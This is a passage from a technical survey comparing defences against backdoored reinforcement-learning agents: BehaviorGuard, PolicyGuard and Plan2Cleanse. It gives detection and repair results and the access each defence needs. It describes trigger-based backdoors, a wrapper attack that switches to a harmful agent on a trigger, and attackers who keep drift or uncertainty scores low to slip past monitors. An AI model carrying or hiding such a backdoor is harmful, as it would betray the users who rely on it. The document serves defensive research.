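The defender judges a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps that have very rare scores, and flags the run if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs. In competitive games, normal behaviour varies with the opponent, so the method also measures how abruptly the scores change. Without this measure, its AUROC in one such game fell from 0.98 to 0.84.

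BehaviorGuard can also start replacing the agent's actions if the score is above a threshold for five steps in a row. At each step, it has a 0.5 probability of substituting a reference action, the most common action at the same point in clean runs. The paper compares this with other defences, using average scores over 1,000 episodes. In the two-player game You Shall Not Pass, one simulated human tries to get past another.

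| Defence | Breakout, clean | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, clean | Space Invaders, trigger | You Shall Not Pass, wins with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 | 18.3% |
| Further training | 435 | 309 | 762 | 752 | 27.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | 318 | 397 | not tested |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 | 707 | 796 | not tested |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 | 43.6% |
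| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 | 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 | 47.8% |

Without a trigger, the undefended agent won 48.7% of its games of You Shall Not Pass. BehaviorGuard and SHINE both restored nearly all of that win rate. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for preparation and 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

In the paper's tests, BIRD and SHINE became less reliable when the attacker limited the change in rewards. BIRD restored 64% of the performance the agent had lost to this attack and SHINE restored 72%, while BehaviorGuard restored slightly more than the agent had lost.

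STRIP was designed for image classifiers, but it also had the best average AUROC, 0.90, in Guo and Huang's tests on Atari. A patch that forces one action on any screen is close to the kind of trigger STRIP was designed to detect.

BehaviorGuard's scores in the Atari games are harder to interpret. In Breakout, the defended agent did better with the trigger than the undefended agent did without it. The reference actions depend only on the time step, not on what is on the screen, so they should be of little use in a game that unfolds differently each time. Atari games can be very repetitive, though, so a memorised sequence may work well. If that explains the result, the repair would be less useful in less repetitive settings, such as driving on public roads.

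The paper reports that backdoored agents drift even when no trigger is present. To detect that drift, the defender needs a baseline from a separate clean agent, which someone who has downloaded a single agent doesn't have. A baseline from the suspect agent's own trigger-free runs can reveal only what changes when the trigger appears. The defence also waits for five suspicious steps, so it may react too late if a single action is enough to cause harm. The paper does not test it against an attacker who tries to keep the drift small.

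#### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard needs even less information from the agent, only the states it encounters and the actions it takes. Guo and Huang fit a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. This statistical model estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is, and the uncertainty is low near the training examples and high far from them.

The simplest case has one stored example z and a similarity k = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Leaving out noise, the uncertainty at a new point x is

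1 − k²

This is 0 if x equals z, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and almost 1 at a distance of 3ℓ. PolicyGuard does the same with many stored examples. It first uses a recurrent network to turn each state and action into a vector that also reflects earlier steps. A combination of state and action that the agent never produced in clean episodes should then get a high score.

PolicyGuard's model takes complete episodes as input, but the defender needs an answer at the current step. PolicyGuard therefore joins the real history up to that step to many different endings from clean episodes and scores each combination. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needed about 64 endings to work well.

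PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 for patches in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's behaviour in four competitive games. SHINE scored 0.819 and 0.796 on the same tasks. Guo and Huang also tested an attack that bypasses learning. The attacker packages a normal agent with a harmful one, and a simple rule switches between them when the trigger appears. Against this attack, STRIP, PolicyCleanse and a query-only version of Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, while PolicyGuard's AUROC rose slightly to 0.868 and 0.878. A defender who could read the program's code might find such a rule easily, so the attack mainly threatens users with query-only access.

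An AUROC of 0.86 still leaves many false alarms. Against a recent attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of normal steps. An episode of 200 normal steps would therefore have about 20 false alarms. PolicyGuard also doesn't suggest a better action, so the user has to decide what the agent should do at each flagged step.

Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about the defence and picks harmful actions with low uncertainty scores. In two competitive games, the attacker couldn't plant the backdoor at poison rates of 40% or less. At higher rates, the agent's normal performance dropped and its uncertainty scores rose again. These results are encouraging, but the attacker used only one strategy, adding noise to normal actions until their scores looked harmless.

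### Searching for triggers by planning

Plan2Cleanse looks for the trigger before anyone activates it, as PolicyCleanse does, but without training a new opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. The search builds a tree of possible opponent actions, simulates how the suspect agent responds, and spends most of its effort on the branches where the agent's reward falls furthest. With r as the agent's reward, the value of an opponent's action a in state s is

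Q(s, a) = −r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the opponent actions a′ that the search has already tried there.

When actions are continuous, the search can't try them all. At each point it picks either a random action or one close to the most damaging action found so far.

Chen, Chin and colleagues ran the search from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes each, and measured how often it found at least one working trigger. In Ant and Humanoid, simulated bodies race each other. The radio network had some backdoors that almost always responded to their triggers, and others that responded sometimes or rarely.

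| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Radio network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse did hardly better than random actions on Ant. Its original paper reported about 80% on Humanoid, but with three times as many episodes.

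The search counts any sequence that reliably makes the agent fail as a trigger, so an ordinary weakness could look like a backdoor. It found no triggers in the clean agents the researchers checked. It may also miss a rare trigger, because no search can cover every sequence. It will miss a backdoor that doesn't reduce the reward, unless the defender specifies which other outcomes count as harmful.

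Plan2Cleanse also protects the agent while it is in use, without changing its weights. If the opponent's action is close to one from a known trigger, the defence simulates several alternative responses and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In Humanoid, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. That is higher than a clean agent's 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead and not from disabling the backdoor. In Ant, the defended agent won 31.3% of its games, compared with 40.3% after fine-tuning with PolicyCleanse.

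Each such decision takes 2,000 simulated steps in the two races and 50 in the radio network. Those 50 steps take about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that application. The defender needs a simulator that predicts the consequences of actions reasonably well, but doesn't need clean data or the agent's weights. Developers of robots and communication networks often already have such a simulator.

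### Access and assumptions

| Defence | Access to the agent | Environment or data | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-subspace projection | Queries | Clean environment | It lies in directions where clean observations hardly vary |
| Activation monitoring | Reading activations | Clean environment | It pushes many activations outside their normal range |
| Neural Cleanse | Reading weights, and changing them to repair the agent | Clean observations | It is a small fixed pattern that leads to one action |
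| PolicyCleanse | Queries, and changing weights to repair the agent | Environment with rewards | It is a sequence of opponent actions that lowers reward |
| BIRD | Reading and changing weights, including the value network | Clean environment | An optimiser can reconstruct it from its effect on reward |
| SHINE | Reading and changing weights | Complete episodes, possibly with triggers | The defender can reconstruct it from those episodes |
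| BehaviorGuard | Queries that return action probabilities | Clean runs as a baseline | It shifts the action probabilities for several steps |
| PolicyGuard | Queries | 20,000 clean episodes | It leads to unfamiliar combinations of state and action |
| Plan2Cleanse | Queries | Simulator with rewards | It lowers reward, and the search can find it |
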